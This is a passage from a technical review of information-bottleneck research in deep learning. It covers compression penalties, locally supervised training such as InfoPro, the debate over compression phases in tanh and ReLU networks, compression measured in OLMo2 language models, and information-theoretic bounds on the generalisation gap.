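The relevance terms raised accuracy by 0.10 and 0.18 points, and compression then lowered it by 0.43 and 0.15. These differences are small, but they don't suggest that compression improves accuracy on ordinary images. Without the relevance terms, compression made the network useless because its last hidden layer no longer depended on the input.

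Wang, Jian and colleagues also trained with the kernel terms but without cross-entropy. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 19.30%, even though the last hidden layer's kernel relevance was 8.72 out of a possible 9, probably because nothing in the training matched each output unit to its class.

Compression improved robustness, at least on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, accuracy under attack rose only from 0% to 8.33%, below the 10% that guessing would give. Wang, Jian and colleagues call the gain without adversarial training modest. When they trained on attacked images, the kernel terms raised ResNet-18's accuracy under AutoAttack, a strong set of attacks, from 43.42% to 44.46%. With TRADES, a better adversarial training method, the gain was only 0.05 points.

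They also prove that, for Gaussian inputs and two classes, a small HSIC between a layer and the input limits how much a small perturbation changes the output on average. As stated, the bound covers one fixed perturbation applied to all inputs, whereas a real attacker chooses a different one for each image.

### What early layers discard

Adding cross-entropy at the output therefore makes a large difference even when the per-layer terms stay the same. In *Revisiting Locally Supervised Learning*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2021) studied what goes wrong when this signal cannot reach the early layers. They divided a 32-layer residual network into modules, attached a small classifier to each, and trained each module on its own cross-entropy, with no gradient passing between modules. On CIFAR-10, the error rose from 7.37% with end-to-end training to 10.30% with two modules and 24.59% with sixteen.

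The first modules of the locally trained networks produced features that a linear classifier could separate much better than the early features of the end-to-end network, but later modules added little. To see why, Wang, Ni and colleagues trained one new network to reconstruct the image from each layer and another to classify from it. Both reconstruction and classification got worse within the first few modules of the locally trained networks, whereas classification accuracy stayed level through all the layers of the end-to-end network.

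These tests measure what another network can extract, which matters more here than exact mutual information. Suppose the label is 1 when exactly one of two fair bits is 1. A layer that copies both bits holds the full bit of label information, but a linear classifier attached to it can only guess. Its variational relevance is zero, so with any positive $\beta$ the layer's objective is best when it discards both bits, even though a later layer could have combined them. Wang, Ni and colleagues' modules lost label information even without a compression term, and the penalty makes this problem worse.

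Sakamoto and Sato describe a similar failure with two classes at different distances from the origin. The first layer is linear and is trained with a linear classifier and weight decay. Training aligns the layer with the one direction that the classifier uses, and weight decay shrinks its weights in the other direction to zero. Later layers then cannot recover the distance from the origin, which would have separated the classes perfectly.

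A further test used a 50-layer network trained block by block, which scored 89.9%. Keeping the early blocks and retraining everything after them end to end raised accuracy only to 90.8%, compared with 94.8% for a network trained end to end from the start. The later layers had enough capacity to do better, but the early blocks passed on too little information.

### A reward for keeping the input

Wang, Ni and colleagues' remedy, a loss called InfoPro, starts from a nuisance variable $R$. This is anything that affects the input but is independent of the label, such as the weather in a photograph of a car. Each module except the last should keep information about the input but discard the nuisance:

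$$-I(Z;X) + \omega\, I(Z;R)$$

where $R$ is the nuisance about which $Z$ holds the most information. Nobody can compute that term directly, but it has a simple bound. The chain rule gives $I(Z;R) + I(Z;Y \mid R) = I(Z;Y,R) \le I(Z;X)$, and because $R$ and $Y$ are independent, $I(Z;Y \mid R) \ge I(Z;Y)$. Hence $I(Z;R) \le I(Z;X) - I(Z;Y)$, and the loss is at most

$$-(1-\omega)\, I(Z;X) - \omega\, I(Z;Y)$$

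Dividing by $\omega$ turns this into the bottleneck objective with $\beta = -(1-\omega)/\omega$. For $\omega$ between 0 and 1, $\beta$ is negative, so the module's objective rewards information about the input, whereas the HSIC bottleneck penalizes it.

If the information terms were computed exactly, copying the input would be optimal, and nothing in the bound would make a module discard the nuisance. In practice, a small decoder measures how well the module's output reconstructs the image, and a small classifier or a contrastive loss measures the output's relevance to the label. A contrastive loss pulls examples of the same class together and pushes others apart. The module has to produce output that these limited networks can use.

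The errors on CIFAR-10 show what each part contributes. The second row is an existing method, decoupled greedy learning, with the same classifier as InfoPro but no reconstruction:

| Local objective | 2 modules | 4 modules | 8 modules | 16 modules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, linear classifier | 10.30% | 16.07% | 21.19% | 24.59% |
| Cross-entropy, larger classifier | 8.69% | 11.48% | 14.17% | 16.21% |
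| Larger classifier and reconstruction | 8.13% | 8.64% | 11.40% | 14.23% |
| Contrastive loss and reconstruction | 7.76% | 8.58% | 11.13% | 12.75% |

With sixteen modules, the larger classifier reduced error by 8.4 points and reconstruction reduced it by another 2. Most of the improvement thus came from a better relevance decoder, although the reward for keeping the input helped at every number of modules. The best error with sixteen modules is still well above the 7.37% of end-to-end training.

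Sakamoto and Sato tried to get the same benefit by rewarding nHSIC between each layer and the input. The reward raised the layers' nHSIC with both input and label, but test accuracy fell, and smaller rewards did not help. They point out that a layer can preserve information without learning anything useful. Pogodin and Latham's objection may also apply, since the reward encourages a layer to reproduce distances between raw images, whereas training with a decoder only requires that the image be recoverable from the layer.

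### Memory and speed

Backpropagation has to store the output of every layer until the gradient comes back. Separate modules need to store only one module's outputs at a time. Wang, Ni and colleagues measured the saving on a 110-layer network for CIFAR-10, with modules of roughly equal memory use. They also tested gradient checkpointing, which saves memory in ordinary training by recomputing some outputs:

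| Training | Test error | Memory | Extra training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| End to end | 6.50% | 9.40 GB | – |
| End to end, checkpointing | 6.50% | 3.91 GB | 27.5% |
| InfoPro, 2 modules | 6.41% | 5.38 GB | 1.1% |
| InfoPro, 4 modules | 6.93% | 3.52 GB | 13.4% |

On ImageNet, training a 152-layer network as two modules cut memory from 26.29 to 15.53 GB per processor, with an error of 21.45%, compared with 21.60% for end-to-end training. Running two modules in parallel on two processors was 1.5 times as fast as the standard way of splitting end-to-end training across two processors. Modules can also train one after another on stored outputs, but with two modules the error for the 110-layer network then rose from 6.42% to 7.34%.

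The best of these results use only two modules, each containing half the network and trained internally by backpropagation. They are therefore stronger evidence for splitting a network once or twice than for giving every layer its own objective.

### Where compression belongs

For separately trained layers, the evidence favours leaving compression until late in the network. Wang, Ni and colleagues varied the weights in a four-module network. The first module did best with a small weight on relevance, which lets it pass more of the input forward, and the third did best with a larger one. They did not test a penalty on information about the input in the last module, so the evidence against early compression is stronger than the evidence for late compression. Where compression happens matters less when the final loss reaches every layer. Wang, Jian and colleagues compressed all the layers of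 such a network with almost no drop in accuracy. GreedyMIB falls between these two cases because it trains each layer with the rest of the network as its decoder.

Compression improved Lyu and colleagues' layer-by-layer networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which seems to contradict this. However, they compute the objective on the low-dimensional output of an auxiliary model attached to each layer, so the layer itself may still pass on information missing from that output.

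Recent local methods protect later layers in other ways. *NoProp* (2025) gives every layer the original image and a noisy version of the label, and the layer learns to remove the noise. The layers no longer form a Markov chain, so image information discarded by an early layer is still available to later ones. In *LocalProp*, Grigore, Georgescu and Ionescu (2026) train a few neighbouring blocks together, then prune the network and fine-tune it briefly. They report good performance on datasets up to the size of ImageNet with a fraction of the peak memory. The number of blocks trained together determines the balance between accuracy and memory.

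*MAN++* (2025) reports matching end-to-end accuracy with much less memory, but describes a noticeable gap between local learning in general and end-to-end training. According to its survey of earlier methods, those with large auxiliary networks perform well but train more slowly and save less memory. The InfoPro table shows the same trade-off, since a better local decoder accounted for most of the accuracy.

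Wider layers can also make up for the disadvantage of local training. Mansur and Zylberberg (2026), in *Increasing Width Allows Greedy Layer-wise Training to Rival End-to-End Backpropagation*, trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 images without labels and then classified each image by its nearest neighbours. In four-layer networks of ordinary width, greedy training was clearly worse than end-to-end training. At 16 times that width the two were almost equal, and at 32 times greedy training was better in all three runs. Part of that lead came from the end-to-end network getting worse late in training. In one run its accuracy peaked at 77.43% and ended at 75.39%, while the greedy network's accuracy peaked at 78.29% and stayed close to that.

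With eight layers, greedy training matched end-to-end training only at the largest width tested, and the end-to-end network's best accuracy during training was still higher. A wider layer can hold more information that its own objective does not reward, which fits Wang, Ni and colleagues' explanation. But making every layer 32 times as wide multiplies the number of weights roughly a thousandfold, which works against the memory savings that make local training attractive.

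## What maximum likelihood compresses without being told to, and whether it matters

If maximum likelihood training already compresses the hidden layers, an explicit compression term adds less. Researchers have argued since 2017 about whether it does. In small networks, the answer depends on the activation function and on how information is measured, and the drop in measured information in the first experiments largely reflected clustering of the layers' outputs. The evidence that such compression improves generalisation is even weaker than the evidence that it occurs.

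### Two phases in a small network

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, trained networks on a problem with 12 binary inputs, the same size as Nguyen and Choi's small test. The 4,096 input patterns were equally likely and held about 0.99 bits of information about a binary label. The layers were up to 12 units wide, narrowed towards the output, and used tanh, which squashes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Training used cross-entropy and stochastic gradient descent, with no other regularisation.

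To get finite information values, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided the range of each neuron's output into 30 equal bins and treated the bin numbers as the layer's output. They repeated the experiment with 50 random initialisations and plotted every layer in the information plane. For the first few hundred epochs, the layers gained information about the label. For most of the remaining 10,000 or so, they lost information about the input. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby called these the fitting phase and the compression phase, and suggested that the compression phase largely explains the absence of overfitting in deep learning.

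Their explanation relied on the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each gradient from a small batch of examples. After about 350 epochs, the average gradient became small compared with its variation between batches. They argued that the weights then drift at random among settings with low training error, which erases details of the input. They also used this drift to explain why deeper networks trained faster. If drift takes time proportional to $e^{\Delta I}$ to remove $\Delta I$ units of information, removing six units in one layer takes $e^6 \approx 403$ steps, while removing two units in each of three layers takes $3e^2 \approx 22$.

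The trained layers also lay very close to the optimal information curve. Much of that curve is flat, which makes the result less impressive. The 4,096 patterns fall into 64 groups whose members have the same label probabilities, so a layer needs at most 6 bits about the input to keep all the label information. Between 6 and 12 bits, any layer that keeps all of it is on the curve, including an exact copy of the input. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby also ran a more demanding test, which compared each layer's mapping with the optimal mapping at the best-fitting $\beta$, and reported agreement within numerical precision. Both tests used the binned outputs.

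"Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information" reports a result that counts against compression as a general benefit. When the networks were trained on only 5% of the patterns, about 205 examples, the compression phase substantially reduced the layers' information about the label. The paper attributes the overfitting in that case largely to compression.

### Activation functions and bins

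Saxe, Bansal and colleagues reproduced the two phases with the original code in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019, updated from a 2018 conference paper). They then replaced tanh with ReLU, whose output has no upper limit, and measured information using 100 bins covering the full range of activity. Information about the input rose throughout training in every ReLU layer. Larger networks trained on MNIST showed the same contrast between tanh and ReLU under a different estimator, which assumes Gaussian noise on the outputs.

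A network with one hidden neuron shows why tanh matters. Its input $X$ is a standard normal variable, and its output is $\tanh(wX)$, sorted into 30 bins. Because the input determines the bin, the binned information is the entropy of the bin number. Their formula gives these values:

| Weight $w$ | Binned information about the input (bits) |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 4.9 |
| 5 | 2.8 |
| 50 | 1.3 |

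With a small weight, most outputs fall in a few bins near zero. With a weight of 1, they spread almost evenly over all 30 bins. With a very large weight, nearly every output is close to −1 or 1, so the bin number carries little more than one bit. The exact information is infinite in every row. The measured information therefore rises and then falls in a tanh network whose weights start small and end large, whatever the network has learned. The weights in the 2017 experiment did grow significantly during training. For a ReLU neuron with bins of fixed width, the measured information keeps growing with the weight.

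Saxe and colleagues also tested the explanation based on random gradients. They removed the randomness by training networks on the whole dataset at every step, and the tanh networks compressed about as much as before. The gradients went through the same transition even in networks that did not compress. They also argued that random drift would spread the weights widely across training runs, but that one can infer little from that spread about how much information a single trained layer carries about its input.

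Compression was also neither necessary nor sufficient for good generalisation. Tanh networks trained on 30% of the patterns compressed but still overfitted. Saxe and colleagues could calculate the information in linear networks exactly, after assuming a fixed amount of noise. These networks did not compress, but some generalised well and others overfitted badly.

Their last experiment is the most relevant to the bottleneck objective because it separated useful from useless input. A linear network received 30 inputs that affected the target and 70 that contributed only noise. The network's total information about the input showed no compression phase, but its information about the 70 useless inputs rose at first and then fell while it was still learning the useful ones. Maximum likelihood can therefore discard irrelevant input, which resembles the bit $B$ in the toy problem, without a visible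 fall in $I(Z;X)$.

### Clustering in noisy networks

The person measuring chooses the bins or the noise to add, and neither choice affects how a deterministic network runs. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, removed this difficulty by training networks with Gaussian noise on every hidden neuron, so that the information is finite and describes the network as it operates. Small amounts of noise had little effect on accuracy. On MNIST, a deterministic convolutional network made 50 errors on average, and one with a noise standard deviation of 0.1 made 51.

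Their simplest example is a single tanh neuron with four equally likely inputs, −3, −1, 1 and 3. Only the last belongs to the second class. Training first moves the four outputs apart, then brings the three from the first class together near −1. With very little noise, four distinguishable outputs carry 2 bits of information. This falls to 1.5 bits when two outputs from the first class become too close to tell apart, and to 0.81 bits when all three do.

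When Goldfeld and colleagues added noise to the 2017 tanh network, its layers' information likewise rose as the outputs spread out and fell as they gathered into clusters, which contained mostly inputs of one class. They then added a penalty that keeps each layer's weight matrix close to orthonormal, so that its neurons rarely saturate. Compression almost disappeared, and test accuracy was 98%, compared with 97% without the penalty. In the unpenalised network, the test loss started rising at around epoch 3,200, while two of the layers were still compressing. The comparison shows that the network could classify just as well with almost no compression, but it does not show that compression did harm, because the penalty changes more than compression.

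Goldfeld and colleagues also corrected part of the earlier criticism by showing that saturation is not the only way to produce clusters. Their tests found compression in a small network with leaky ReLU units, which never saturate, and in a linear network that projected its input onto fewer dimensions.

For deterministic networks, they concluded that the binned values had been measuring clustering. In the 2017 network, the exact information is constant at 12 bits for almost all weights, because each of the 4,096 patterns produces a different output. Binned values fall when outputs crowd into fewer bins, so they are a usable but coarse measure of clustering. In the convolutional network, even two bins per neuron gave nearly all of 10,000 images different codes, so whole layers showed no compression. Most individual neurons in the layer they examined did show compression. Distances between images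 confirmed that the later layers had brought images of the same class together.

This is the geometry that Amjad and Geiger recommend rewarding directly. Cross-entropy already produces some of it.

### Better measurements of the same question

The dispute continued because each side could blame the other's estimates. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen report in *Information Bottleneck* (2021) that Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied to the criticism with a ReLU network that showed two phases. Saxe and colleagues tried two more estimators and still did not find two phases. Drawing on a review by Geiger, Lorenzen and colleagues list six studies that observed a compression phase, six that did not (including Nguyen and Choi's), and nine with mixed results.

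One study avoided estimation by training networks whose neurons can output only a limited set of values. Because the network itself uses these rounded values, the information can be computed exactly, without later binning. On the 2017 problem, every layer had a fitting phase. The output layer compressed in all experiments, the last hidden layer compressed only with tanh, and no hidden ReLU layer did. Wide networks lost almost no information even at low precision. The original observation therefore holds for some tanh layers, but not for hidden layers in general.

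Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, adapted the measurement to the range of each layer's activity. They found compression without saturation, but it varied widely between initialisations. L2 regularisation, a form of weight decay, increased compression and prevented overfitting. Only compression of the last layer was positively correlated with generalisation. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes a similar result on MNIST, where a ReLU network compressed when trained with weight decay but not with cross-entropy alone.

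These results make weight decay important in any comparison. Elad and colleagues' noisy compression penalty behaves like weight decay when weights are small. If weight decay also compresses layers, a baseline that includes it already has some of the compression the penalty is supposed to add.

*A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) reports compression phases for five activation functions under a generalised version of the bottleneck, which measures a different quantity from $I(Z;X)$. The generalised version may describe learning better, but these results cannot show that $I(Z;X)$ falls in networks where direct measurements found no fall.

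### Compression from the shape of the network

Some compression may come from the architecture, regardless of how the network is trained. Armano (2025), in *Information flow in multilayer perceptrons*, argues that fitting comes from the weights and compression from the usual narrowing of layers towards the output, so both happen together. This agrees with Saxe and colleagues' result on useless inputs. Armano's article is theoretical and reports no experiments on trained networks.

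Armano's framework divides the input's information twice, into relevant and irrelevant and into kept and removed. In the toy problem, the input's 2 bits consist of 0.531 relevant and 1.469 irrelevant bits. A layer that copies $A$ keeps all the relevant information and 0.469 bits of the rest, and removes 1 bit. Armano then proposes minimising

$$\alpha\, H(Z \mid Y) + (1-\alpha)\, H(Y \mid Z)$$

which penalises irrelevant information that the layer keeps and uncertainty about the label that remains. For a deterministic layer, $H(Z \mid Y) = I(Z;X) - I(Z;Y)$. Substituting this gives $-I(Z;Y) + \alpha\, I(Z;X)$ plus a constant, which is the ordinary bottleneck objective with $\beta = \alpha$. The framework thus describes the same trade-off in different terms.

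Narrowing a layer does not by itself guarantee compression, because a few neurons with unlimited precision can hold as much information as many. A layer's width matters once there is noise, rounding or a decoder of limited ability.

Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) use such a decoder in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* to separate the effect of architecture from that of training. They pass small patches of a convolutional layer's input through the layer and fit a linear decoder to reconstruct the patches from the output. Their measure, $R^2$, is the share of the patches' variance that the decoder recovers on new images. Like Tishby and Zaslavsky's compression term $I(Z_{l-1};Z_l)$, it compares each layer with the one before.

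They tested nine networks trained on ImageNet and two architectures trained on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which makes 13 models. In seven of the ImageNet networks, counting only layers with filters larger than one pixel, the decoder recovered nearly all the variance at the first layer but only 10% to 40% of it at the last. Much of this follows from the ratio between the number of directions that the input patches really occupy and the number of output channels. Four layers of ResNet-50 with identical dimensions show the pattern:

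| Effective compression ratio | Share of variance recovered |
|---|---|
| 3.5 | 0.85 |
| 6.8 | 0.52 |
| 6.9 | 0.52 |
| 7.6 | 0.38 |

To find what training adds, Spiridonov and colleagues replaced one layer's weights with random ones, gave it the same input patches and fitted a new decoder. The decoders recovered less from the trained layers than from the random ones in 10 of the 13 models, but the differences were small. Averaged over layers, the difference (trained minus random) ranged from −0.103 in AlexNet to +0.039 in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with a mean of about −0.013 over all 13 models. They treat effects below about 0.01 as within the decoder's uncertainty, and three of the ten negative results are that small.

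The net difference is small because larger changes partly cancel. Copying only the directions of the trained weights (their singular vectors) into a random layer raised recoverability in 11 of the 13 models. Copying only how strongly the trained layer amplifies each direction, or only how often its neurons fire, lowered it in all 13.

So ordinary training does not make a convolutional layer much more compressive than a random layer of the same shape, at least for this decoder. But $R^2$ measures a share of variance, regardless of relevance. In the toy problem, a layer that keeps only $A$ and one that keeps only $B$ both score 0.5. The random-weight test also changes one layer at a time, so it omits the effect of training on the layer's input, which can be large. In the last layer of ResNet-18, recoverability was 0.93 after training on CIFAR-10 and 0.49 after CIFAR-100, and random weights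 in the probed layers gave almost the same average gap between the two datasets. All the measurements are from finished networks, so they cannot establish whether compression happened in a separate phase.

### Language models

Training a model to predict the next token with cross-entropy loss is also maximum likelihood. In *Learning Is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) looked for the two phases in OLMo2, a family of language models whose developers published checkpoints from throughout training. The study used 10,000 text samples and models with 1, 7 and 32 billion parameters.

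Binning every neuron would take too much memory at this scale. Conklin and colleagues instead scale each token's vector to unit length, compare it with a fixed set of random directions, and convert the similarities into shares that add up to one. The entropy of the average shares measures how widely a layer's vectors spread over the directions. Information about a token is the drop in this entropy when only that token's vectors are counted. They average the result over all layers. For the input $X$ they use the current token or a few preceding ones, since most longer contexts occur only once, and for $Y$ they use the tokens that follow.

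The 7- and 32-billion-parameter models first gained information about what follows and then lost information about the input. The second phase began roughly when the loss started to level off. The smallest model completed the first phase, but then oscillated and moved slowly away from what Conklin and colleagues call the bound on optimal compression.

That bound is the line $I(Z;Y) = I(Z;X)$, which they acknowledge is generally looser than the true information curve. The gap can be large. In the toy problem, an optimal layer with 0.531 bits about the input has 0.320 bits about the label, a ratio of 0.60, and no layer can exceed a ratio of 0.64. When $X$ is only a few tokens, the line is not even a strict limit, because the model's vectors also depend on earlier words that help predict the next one. Distance from the line therefore does not measure distance from the best possible representation.

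Across 47 models from six families, the ratio $I(Z;Y)/I(Z;X)$ correlated with average performance on six benchmarks at 0.52. Information about the current token alone correlated with performance at −0.38, and information about the following token had almost no correlation with it. In the better models, a larger share of the information was also about combinations of several tokens. A fall in token information can therefore mean that a model represents context better, rather than that it discards the input.

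Conklin and colleagues measured how well a model's vectors distinguish answers that people preferred from answers they rejected. This predicted performance better than compression did, with a correlation of 0.76. Which information a model keeps seems to matter more than how much it compresses. None of these correlations shows that adding a compression term to training would improve a model.

### A bound on the generalisation gap

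A theoretical reason to compress would be a guarantee that a layer with less information about the input generalises better. The Shamir bound that Tishby and Zaslavsky used concerns errors in estimating relevance. A later conjecture applied directly to the generalisation gap $\Delta$, which is the expected loss on new data minus the average loss on the $n$ training examples. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

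$$\Delta \le \sqrt{\frac{2^{I(X;Z)} + \log(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023) point out in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* that this fails when the same data train the encoder. Low $I(X;Z)$ does not prevent memorisation in the weights. Suppose half of a huge number of possible inputs have label 1, and a layer outputs 1 only for the training inputs with that label. It classifies every training example correctly but nearly always outputs 0 on new data, where it does no better than guessing. Yet its information about the input is almost zero, because training inputs are so rare.

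Their theorem adds a term for this. Let $\phi_l$ be the part of the network up to layer $l$, and $S$ the randomly drawn training set. With high probability,

$$\Delta \le \min_l \left[ G_l \sqrt{\frac{\big(I(X;Z_l \mid Y) + I(\phi_l;S)\big)\ln 2 + C_l}{n}} + \frac{G'_l}{\sqrt n} \right]$$

The quantities $G_l$ and $C_l$ grow at most logarithmically with $n$, while $G'_l$ also grows with the square root of a new term, $I(\phi_l;S)$, which measures how much the encoder depends on its training data. In the memorisation example, this term is more than one bit per training example, so the bound does not shrink as $n$ grows. For an encoder fixed in advance, such as one trained on other data, the term is zero.

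The theorem assumes a bounded loss, finitely many possible inputs and finitely many possible encoders, as on a digital computer. For continuous inputs, Kawaguchi and colleagues use binned or noisy information values and add a term to the bound for how much binning changes the loss. Coarser bins lower the information but increase this term, so one can't make the bound small just by choosing convenient bins.

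The theorem uses $I(X;Z \mid Y)$, the residual information that the conditional entropy bottleneck penalises, so a layer can reduce this term to zero and still identify the label. The information also no longer appears in an exponent. With $n = 60{,}000$ and 20 bits in each formula's information term, the older formula gives about 3. The corresponding part of the new formula, $\sqrt{20 \ln 2/60{,}000}$, is about 0.015 before including the constants and the encoder term.

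### Correlations with the gap

Kawaguchi and colleagues tested whether the quantities in the bound predict the gap in real networks. They trained 540 residual networks on subsets of 15,000 images from CIFAR-10, without a compression penalty, and varied the architecture, weight decay and batch size. To obtain finite values, they added noise to the layers' outputs for the measurement only. The table gives correlations with the gap in loss. Pearson's coefficient measures how closely the relation follows a straight line, and Spearman's considers only the ranking:

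| Measure | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| $I(X;Z_l)$, average over layers | 0.21 | 0.85 |
| $I(X;Z_l)$, smallest over layers | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| $I(X;Z_l \mid Y)$, smallest over layers | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Weights' information about the training set, whole network | 0.29 | 0.54 |
| $I(X;Z_l \mid Y)$ plus encoder term, average over layers | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| $I(X;Z_l \mid Y)$ plus encoder term, smallest over layers | 0.85 | 0.86 |

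The sum in the theorem is the best predictor, but it ranks networks barely better than the average of $I(X;Z_l)$ does, and conditioning on the label does not help. In another test, 216 small networks classified points in a plane into five classes, with an estimate of $I(X;Z)$ held roughly constant. The sum's correlation with the gap was only 0.41.

These are associations across networks that also differed in weight decay and other settings. Weight decay could reduce both the information and the gap, even if neither affects the other.

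### What the bound does not imply for a compression penalty

The theorem takes the minimum over layers, so one layer with a small sum is enough, and there is no reason from the theorem to compress every layer. The experiments support this, since the smallest sum predicted the gap far better than the average or the largest did. Deeper layers tend to hold less information about the input, but the encoder that produces them has more weights and depends more on the training set. The best layer has the smallest sum of that information and that dependence.

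A penalty on $I(X;Z)$ also acts on only one part of that total, so training could respond by making the encoder depend more on the training data, as in the memorisation example. The theorem limits the gap, but users care about the loss on new data. That loss can be high even when the gap is near zero, as with a constant layer, which discards everything about the input.

For the stochastic layers of VIB and JointMIB, $C_l$ also contains a term proportional to $H(Z_l \mid X,Y)$, the entropy of the layer's own noise. If this term has the same weight as $I(X;Z_l \mid Y)$, the two add up to $H(Z_l \mid Y)$. In the toy problem, an exact copy of $A$ has 0.469 bits of residual information and no noise. Adding 10% noise reduces the residual information to 0.211 bits but adds 0.469 bits of noise entropy, so the total rises to 0.680. Compressing a layer by adding noise can therefore loosen the bound.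 Kawaguchi and colleagues regard the noise term as small for large $n$ because it does not grow with the amount of data, but the information in a fixed layer does not grow with it either.

They also tested explicit penalties by training 216 small deterministic networks and measuring information by binning. Imposing a bottleneck penalty made $I(X;Z)$ and $I(X;Z \mid Y)$ worse predictors of the generalisation gap, which suggests that a measure that tracks generalisation in ordinary networks can become less predictive once training targets it.

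Kawaguchi and colleagues describe controlling the bottleneck as one way to limit generalisation error, but "not the only or necessary way". Later evidence supports that caution. Tavakoli and Bose's VIB networks had a higher test loss than networks trained by maximum likelihood, even with small training sets, and the gains Lyu and colleagues found from a penalty were for layers trained separately.
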